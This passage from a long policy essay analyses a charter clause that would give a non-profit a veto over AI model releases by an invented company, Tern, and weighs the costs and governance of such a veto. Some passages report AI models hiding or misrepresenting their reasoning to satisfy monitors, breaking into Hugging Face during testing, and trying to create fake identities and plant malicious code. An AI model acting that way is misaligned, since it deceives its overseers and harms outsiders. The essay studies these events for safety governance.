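| The same hacking model, making 100 attempts at each task | No | Yes, if the laboratory also allows 100 attempts | It depends on how Tern chose to test it |

The draft bases the consent requirement on measured capability. Tern needs consent to release a model unless the laboratory has found the model to be below the danger level, so Tern must ask when tests are inconclusive. If Tern needed consent only after the laboratory had found a danger, it could release without consent any model that the laboratory couldn't assess. The drawback for Tern is that it will need consent more often as models get harder to test.

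The charter itself states the danger level, which avoids the problem in Seavitt, and the laboratory determines whether a model reaches it. The three dangers come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The draft omits those figures because a laboratory can test whether a model can plan an attack but can't estimate with much confidence how many people the attack would hurt.

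Tern and the non-profit would jointly appoint the laboratory to a three-year term, and it would stay on until they agreed on a replacement. If Tern chose alone, it could look for a lenient laboratory.

### What the non-profit sees, and when it can refuse

Tern's public disclosures would be incomplete and could arrive too late for the non-profit to use them in deciding whether to consent to a release. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from its transparency report and publish the report when it deploys the model.

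Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so that METR could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that this evidence might help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

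The non-profit needs to see what METR saw, so the draft entitles it to the same evidence that Tern's own risk staff have. This request is plausible, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. In return, the non-profit would keep the evidence confidential. It could still announce that it had refused a release and, like METR, disclose whether its reasons depended on something it couldn't publish.

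Tern might hand over the evidence late or leave some of it out. The judge in Seavitt did not object to a charter that refers to a private agreement to establish a limited fact, such as whether a party has breached it. Tern's charter could therefore bar releases while Tern is in breach of its contract to supply evidence.

The draft requires the non-profit to honestly believe that the release is dangerous, but not to prove it. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained uncertain about it. If the non-profit had to prove the danger, it would lose whenever the evidence was ambiguous.

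The draft could instead let the non-profit refuse for any reason. This would be easiest to enforce, but Tern couldn't challenge a refusal even if the non-profit blocked a model because it disliked one of Tern's customers. Requiring refusals to be "reasonable" would protect Tern better, but a judge would then have to decide whether a fear about a new kind of model was reasonable, perhaps after months of expert evidence. Requiring good faith and written reasons is a compromise. Tern can challenge a refusal if the reasons are about prices or politics, or if emails show that the non-profit didn't believe them.

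The time limit lets Tern plan. To launch on 1 June, it has to deliver the evidence by 2 May, or by 2 April to allow for further tests. The clause should also name the server or inbox where the evidence counts as delivered. Section 116 of the Delaware Code has a default rule for electronic delivery, but the rule doesn't cover a document that a charter calls a notice.

### Disputes, amendments and mergers

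The expert answers only narrow factual questions, because an expert who decided whether a model was safe enough would in effect hold the veto. The release is on hold while the expert works, so the draft allows only ten days.

Tern's charter can't send every dispute to a private arbitrator. Under section 115, no charter may bar internal corporate claims from Delaware's courts, and those include claims to interpret or enforce the charter. So the expert can supply a fact, but either side can still sue over its legal consequences. Section 102(f) also forbids the charter from making the non-profit pay Tern's legal costs if the non-profit loses such a case, which matters a good deal to a small charity facing a company with hundreds of lawyers.

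The non-profit's class vote covers only amendments that harm its share, and Tern could argue that an amendment merely "clarifies" the danger level. The draft therefore requires consent to every change. The final wording should express this as a vote of all of Class S because, under section 242(b)(4), if a charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only the same larger vote can remove that requirement.

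This protection makes the danger level hard to update, which is another reason to define the dangers in general terms and let the laboratory choose the tests.

For mergers, the draft is broader than the Avatex wording because it names conversions and covers deals in which a buyer takes only the models or the staff. The non-profit could instead ask for a vote on every merger, but the draft lets a deal go ahead without one if the buyer adopts the same terms. The non-profit therefore gives up some bargaining power over a sale that may have nothing to do with safety. The draft keeps the veto in place after Tern goes public. Ordinary investors' vetoes usually end at that point, and Tern's underwriters, the banks that sell its shares, would probably prefer that this one did too.

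### A lock on the release system

Without the digital key, Tern could publish a model in an afternoon and argue about it in court afterwards. When Tern finishes a model, a program could compute a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The non-profit would then sign the fingerprint with its secret key. Customer-facing servers would check for the signature before loading the model, and Tern's storage system would check for it before a copy could leave.

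Tern's engineers run those servers, so they could remove the check. But they would have to do it deliberately, probably with several colleagues watching, and nobody could later claim to have misunderstood what the clause covers. The system can also alert the non-profit as soon as someone tampers with the check, which might give the non-profit a few hours to seek an emergency order.

An outside firm could run the check on separate hardware, which would be harder to bypass, but a fault at that firm could stop Tern from restarting its own products. The simplest alternative is to have no lock and rely on Tern's promise. That is probably fine for a model that runs only on Tern's servers, but it is a bad idea for published weights.

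### Five cases

**A preview for 50 customers.** The laboratory's tests of Tern's new model, Tern 5, were inconclusive. Tern offers the model to 50 businesses for six weeks and calls this a preview. The draft clause covers the preview because the businesses are third parties.

The laboratory is also a third party. Read literally, the draft stops Tern from giving it the model before the non-profit consents, but the non-profit is waiting for the laboratory's results. SB 53 avoids this problem by exempting access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model. If Tern copied that exemption, it could describe its 50 customers as evaluators, since companies do collect feedback from previews. To prevent this, the clause could exempt only the laboratory, the non-profit and a few named testers who pay nothing and don't receive the weights.

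**Weights licensed to an affiliate.** Tern licenses Tern 5 to a sister company in Ireland, which plans to sell it. The first draft may well not cover this, because Tern can argue that a company in the same group isn't a third party, and a Delaware court won't interpret unclear words in favor of the holder of a special right. SB 53 defines "affiliate" so that the state can add up a group's revenue, but it doesn't say whether an affiliate is a third party. The repaired wording covers anyone other than Tern, except affiliates that have adopted the same terms. The Irish company would then need consent before it sold the model.

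The non-profit approves Tern 5. Tern then trains it further on computer security and releases the result as Tern 5.1. The draft doesn't cover this release because Tern can say that 5.1 isn't a new model.

A compute trigger would miss it as well. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If Tern 5 took 6 × 10^25 operations, an extra 1% brings the total to 6.06 × 10^25, still well below the threshold. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

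The clause can fix this by comparing test scores. Suppose Tern 5 completes 20% of the laboratory's hacking tasks, and three updates raise this to 24%, 28% and 32%. If the clause allows an increase of up to ten points over the last version that the non-profit approved or the laboratory cleared, the third update exceeds the limit and Tern has to ask for consent. If each update were compared with the previous week's version instead, Tern could add four points a week indefinitely. Tern could run the laboratory's automated tests itself before each update, and the laboratory could check a sample.

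**Internal research use.** Tern holds Tern 5 back from customers but sets hundreds of copies to work on its own research. The draft deliberately doesn't cover this, because no one outside Tern has the model. But the non-profit wouldn't be told about it either. SB 53 treats internal use separately from deployment. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

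Tern could add a second veto over internal use, but the non-profit would then be supervising Tern's research as well as its products. A smaller change would be to give the non-profit a right to notice. Tern would have to tell the non-profit before giving an uncleared model access to the internet or permission to change Tern's own systems, and would send the non-profit the same summaries it sends to the state.

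The same gap would also let Tern's staff run the model themselves and sell the results, such as a list of weaknesses in a bank's software, without giving any customer access to the model. The repaired definition covers work that Tern does with the model for somebody else.

At two o'clock on a Sunday morning, Tern's engineers discover that a string of characters switches off Tern 5's refusals. They have an emergency patch within an hour. The draft lets them release it without consent, but the lock blocks it because the patch changes the weights file and the old signature no longer matches. The only signing key belongs to a charity whose staff are asleep.

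Tern therefore needs an emergency key, which should alert the non-profit whenever anyone uses it. The exemption also needs limits, because Tern could bundle the fix with a better hacking ability and call both urgent. The revised exemption covers only the change that fixes the flaw, and it expires after 14 days unless the laboratory clears the patched model or the non-profit approves it. It doesn't allow Tern to publish weights, since publishing new weights doesn't recall the old ones. Tern never needs permission to switch a model off, tighten its filters or go back to an approved version.

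With these repairs, the parts of the clause that failed would read as follows:

> Tern must not approve or carry out the release of a new or changed model without the non-profit's written consent, unless the laboratory has found that the model is below the danger level. Releasing a model means giving anyone other than Tern a copy of it or access to it, or using it to do work for them. "Anyone" includes affiliates that have not adopted these terms, but excludes the non-profit, the laboratory, and up to ten named testers who pay nothing, use the model only for testing and receive no copy of the weights. A model counts as changed if it has weaker safeguards than the last version that the non-profit approved or the laboratory cleared, or if it scores more than ten points above that version on any of the laboratory's danger tests. Tern may use its emergency key to release a change that only fixes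 an urgent security flaw. It must tell the non-profit within 24 hours, and must withdraw the change after 14 days unless the laboratory has cleared the changed model or the non-profit has approved it. Tern may not use this key to publish weights. Tern must give the non-profit seven days' notice before it lets a model that the laboratory has not cleared use the internet or change Tern's own systems.

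## Would a release veto make AI safer, and who would accept one?

With the repaired clause in its charter, Tern could not release a dangerous model unless the non-profit agreed. The argument for giving the non-profit that power has four premises:

1. Releasing a model can seriously harm people outside the company.
2. The company's managers have reasons to give that harm too little weight.
3. The holder of a veto can judge a release better than they can.
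4. Refusing a release reduces the harm.

### Harm, and who pays for it

A general release gives a model to people its maker can't vet, and companies act as if this worries them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

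Refusing a release can also hurt outsiders. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software helps a thief, but it also helps the bank if the bank gets to use it first. A veto holder who considers only the thief will refuse too often.

Tern's managers would pay for some of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, but their share would be smallest in the worst disasters. If Tern is worth $100 billion and its model causes $1 trillion of damage, Tern goes bankrupt and other people bear at least 90% of the loss.

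Market pressure can also lead a company to abandon its good intentions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, starts from a model by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In it, a buyer offers a high price for a clean company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder with a tiny stake knows that her decision won't change the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it, and she sells. The directors expect this and make the company pollute before a buyer can, so that no such buyer can offer more than the company is already worth.

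A hostile takeover isn't much of a threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, because ordinary shareholders don't control either company. The chapter argues that the pressure on both companies comes from "superstakeholders", such as staff and technology partners with a large stake in future profits. An engineer with $10 million of stock loses $500,000 on paper if a delayed release cuts the company's value by 5%.

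Managers sometimes take outside harm into account and hold back without being forced to. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't go public in 2026 because it wanted to put safety first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

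But managers can reverse these decisions as freely as they made them. Mills also spoke to employees who fear that executives will choose profits over safety. This is weak evidence because the employees were anonymous and predicting what their bosses would do, though they know those bosses better than most people do.

### A $20 billion release

Even if managers give too little weight to harm outside the company, a veto helps only if its holder gives that harm more weight than they do. That depends partly on what the holder stands to gain.

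Suppose Tern, an invented company, has a new model worth $20 billion to it. The model also has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion, so the expected harm to others is $5 billion. For simplicity, assume that Tern would pay none of that cost and that nobody else would gain from the release.

If every dollar counts equally, the release is worth $15 billion overall and should go ahead. (Many people would reject that calculation if the losses were deaths, or because the people at risk never agreed to bear the risk.) If the chance of disaster were 25%, the expected harm would be $25 billion and Tern should withhold the model.

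| Holder | At $5 billion of expected harm | At $25 billion of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 2% of Tern and cares only about money | Approves, rightly | Approves, wrongly |
| May sell its consent and keep the money | Approves for a price | Approves for a price, wrongly |
| Has no stake, takes no payment and cares only about harm | Refuses, wrongly | Refuses, rightly |

The 2% owner gains $400 million from the release, whatever happens to anyone else. Making this owner care about other people doesn't necessarily fix the problem. If it cares about a stranger's dollar as much as its own, it compares its $400 million with $5 billion of harm and refuses a release that should go ahead. It would approve only if it valued a stranger's dollar at less than eight cents.

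Selling consent looks better in theory. Suppose the veto holder plans to pass any payment on to the people at risk. If the expected harm is $5 billion, the holder would want at least that much, Tern would pay up to $20 billion, and they could agree on a price in between. If the expected harm is $25 billion, they couldn't agree on a price, and Tern would not release the model. Both results are right, because Tern has to pay for the harm it might cause.

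But a holder that keeps the money has no reason to ask for that much. It might accept $1 billion to approve a release with $25 billion of expected harm, or demand $1 billion to approve a harmless one. Selling consent would also weaken the holder's case for an injunction.

The holder with no stake and no payment gets nothing for approving a release and may be blamed if the model causes a disaster, so it will tend to refuse. But if its staff are overworked or want to stay on good terms with Tern, they may sign without reading much.

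This holder does best when there is an option besides approving or refusing the release. Suppose better filters and a month's delay would cost Tern $1 billion and cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, and the net value of the release would rise from $15 billion to $18 billion. Managers who count only Tern's money wouldn't choose the safer release. The 2% owner would lose $20 million by insisting on it, and the holder who can sell its consent might prefer cash. A non-profit that may neither own shares nor accept payment for its consent can refuse until Tern adds the filters.

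So a veto may do more good by changing releases than by stopping them. Tern's clause suits this use because Tern can see what to fix from the non-profit's written reasons.

### Can the holder tell 5% from 25%?

In the example, the right decision changes when the chance of disaster passes 20%. No existing test can estimate such a chance that precisely, and the company runs most of the tests.

The company may not know the answer either. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A non-profit with full access to those results would have been just as uncertain.

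The models can make this worse. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If Tern's model did this, Tern could honestly hand over everything it had and still mislead the non-profit.

A supporter of vetoes can reply that Tern's managers must also decide on the same poor evidence. When nobody can measure the danger, the decision depends more on what the person making it wants to be true, and a non-profit with no stake has less reason to hope the model is safe. That is a good argument for an independent holder, but it doesn't tell the holder what to do. If every test is inconclusive, Tern will need consent for every release, and the non-profit will have to decide with little evidence.

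The choice of people then matters a lot. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the selection of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Tern would take the same gamble, but could reduce the risk by paying for technical staff who work only for the non-profit.

### When the nonprofit owns 26%

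The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose safety committee can halt releases, owns 26% of OpenAI, so a release worth $20 billion to the company would be worth $5.2 billion to the Foundation.

That is slightly more than the $5 billion of expected harm in the example. A holder who gave equal weight to its own money and strangers' losses would therefore rightly approve the release. A large stake can correct excessive caution. But if the same holder gave strangers' losses one-tenth the weight of its own money, it would approve releases with up to $52 billion of expected harm.

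The Foundation held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a refusal cut the value of that stake by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8 billion, or about 200 times its grants for the year.

The directors wouldn't keep that money, but they help decide which causes receive it. In *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter suggest that this weakens the directors' will to sacrifice profit. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Even a director who isn't greedy could give in, if she sincerely believed that $5.2 billion spent on medical research would do more good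 than a delay.

It helps that her duty is to ignore such considerations in safety decisions, and that the chair of the safety committee doesn't sit on the company's board. The Foundation could go further and sell its stake, since its special Class N share would let it keep control of the board, as Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. But selling so much stock would take years, and until it finished, the Foundation would have a strong interest in a high share price.

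### If a rival releases anyway

If Tern's non-profit refuses a release, Tern's customers may get a similar model from somebody else. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because rivals without guardians will rush to take the opportunities those companies give up.

There is some evidence for this. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

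A refusal prevents more harm the further ahead the company is. Suppose the $5 billion of expected harm from Tern's model would build up evenly over two years, and a rival will release an equally dangerous model in six months. Tern's refusal then prevents only the first six months of harm, or $1.25 billion. If the rival has worse safeguards and Tern's customers move to it, the refusal could increase total harm.

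Six months can still be useful, because software companies could fix the flaws the model would have exploited and Tern could build better filters. The refusal might also influence rivals, though they wouldn't have to follow. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

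Tern's non-profit could take rivals into account by considering only how much harm Tern would add to what is already available. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It had previously paused work on models that it could class as dangerous, but it said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter quote. This approach is sensible for a single company, but if every veto holder adopted it, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

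A veto at one company is therefore most useful when that company is well ahead, or when its model can do something dangerous that no rival's model can. Otherwise several companies would need vetoes, and they probably wouldn't all agree to them without a law.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually expect people who guard a company's mission to give in to its investors. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but warn of the opposite danger, which they call "double trouble", in which guardians act boldly and harm both the investors and their own mission.

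The directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales in the West Bank, but the company's licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell there. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman in November 2023. When an executive objected that the directors couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Several researchers known for caution later left too, and some started competing companies.

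Two cases can't show how often this happens, and the second is hard to interpret. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, for Altman's firing. Fried and Reiter reply that both episodes backfired whatever the motives were. (Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

Both sets of directors also did far more than refuse a release. OpenAI's staff revolted because they were about to lose their chief executive and perhaps their company. Seven hundred people seem less likely to resign over a three-month delay to one model, though they might if the delays continued. A narrow veto leaves less room for a dramatic mistake, which is another reason to define the danger precisely and to stop the non-profit from refusing releases on other grounds.

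That doesn't answer a more basic complaint from Fried and Reiter, who call guardians "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them for doing a bad job. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which lets stockholders override the trust. Gioino quotes Fried predicting that Anthropic's guardians will back off if investors really dislike their plans.

This could be a serious weakness in a release veto. Investors will dislike a refusal most when the model is very valuable, and a very capable model may be both valuable and dangerous. Fried and Reiter think investors probably wouldn't remove guardians if humanity were really at risk. They may be right if the danger is obvious, but the evidence will usually be ambiguous, and investors would be judging it while losing money.

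Tern could separate the two questions. Its charter could let 85% of stockholders replace the non-profit with another independent body from an agreed list, but keep any existing refusal in force for six months. Investors could then remove an incompetent veto holder, but not as a way to get a refused release through. The replacement might still be more lenient, so the list would need as much care as the original choice.

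### A model that stays inside

A release veto doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model, so the company wouldn't need consent for it. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and tasks that the model carried out on its own, according to Axios.

Unreleased models can hurt outsiders too, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Even careful tests can go wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of the 19 actions came from one Anthropic model.

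A veto might even push a company toward internal use. If the non-profit refuses to let Tern sell a model, Tern can still benefit from it by using it to develop the next one. Tern would then have a more capable model sooner, and fewer outsiders would know what it could do. People at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep their best models inside the company. Mills reports that some of them would sell products built with those models but never give customers the models themselves. Anthropic responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

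The repaired clause closes part of this gap, but it only gives the non-profit notice of some internal uses, with no power to stop them.

A veto over all internal use would be impractical. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it never means to release. A more workable rule would require consent when a model moves from testing to regular work, such as when Tern wants to run more than 1,000 copies at once or let the model edit the code that trains its successor.

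Even that rule would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still in testing. To prevent such an accident, Tern would need strict rules about how it isolates models during tests and who can shut a test down. Those rules have to work within minutes, and a non-profit with 30 days to answer can't act that quickly.

### What would a veto cost in funding?

Investors in the most sought-after AI companies are giving up vetoes, according to *When Everyone Wants In*, which the law firm Goodwin published in May 2026. Founders often ask for control of the board and ten votes per share, and they also limit what investors can block. For example, an investor may be able to veto a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than a set multiple of its investment. A fund that invested $50 million with a multiple of two could block a sale that would pay it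 $80 million but not one that would pay it $120 million.

Founders are also getting vetoes, attached to their common stock. These can cover sales of the company, new financing, hiring and firing executives, and material changes in the company's direction. Goodwin points out that founders use these rights as stockholders, not directors, which reduces concerns about their duties to the company.

So founders who compete this hard for control would probably resist a release veto held by someone else. Fried told Gioino that having to win over mission guardians can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the researchers who left OpenAI after 2023, founded AI companies that have no guardians who can override investors. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose such guardians unless investors can remove them.

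Nobody has measured what a release veto would cost a company when it raises money, but the cost would depend on how much investors think the veto lowers the company's value. Suppose Tern is worth $100 billion and wants to raise $10 billion. Without a veto, the new investors would get 9.1% of the company. If they think the veto makes Tern worth 3% less, they will ask for 9.3%, which the founders could easily accept. If they fear something like the Ben & Jerry's dispute and value Tern at $80 billion, they will ask for 11.1%. A narrow veto with a deadline should keep the discount closer to 3% than to 20%, because investors can estimate the cost of a few delays.

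Anthropic's unusual governance hasn't stopped it from raising money. With its trust in place, it raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation and listed its shares in November. That is encouraging, but the trust can't veto releases and stockholders can override it, so the investors accepted a much weaker check than Tern would ask them to accept.

### When a safety-minded investor has leverage

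Goodwin finds that the founders of the most sought-after AI companies now have the most leverage at the first round of institutional investment, sometimes earlier. A safety-minded fund is badly placed to demand a veto at that point, because the founders can take somebody else's money. But it can offer them a higher valuation in return. Suppose other funds value a start-up at $40 million before new investment, so that $10 million would buy 20% of the company. The safety-minded fund could value it at $50 million and take 16.7% for the same $10 million, on condition that a non-profit gets a golden share.

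This is still the best time to ask, because the company has few stockholders who need to agree and no finished model waiting for release. Goodwin notes that terms agreed at a moment of great leverage tend to outlast it, so a veto that a willing founder writes into the first charter might last a long time. It adds that these founder-friendly terms affect only a narrow part of the market. In an ordinary start-up, where investors still get their usual protective provisions, a fund could add model releases to the list, but most of the companies that can afford to build the most dangerous models are in that narrow part.

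Investors can regain leverage later, when a company needs more money than most of them can supply. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made new funding for OpenAI conditional on replacing a structure that capped investors' profits. A safety-minded investor of that size could set a condition that puts safety ahead of profit. An investor supplying 1% of a round probably couldn't, unless it persuaded larger investors to join it.

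Governments have leverage of another kind, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware showed when OpenAI needed them not to block its restructuring.
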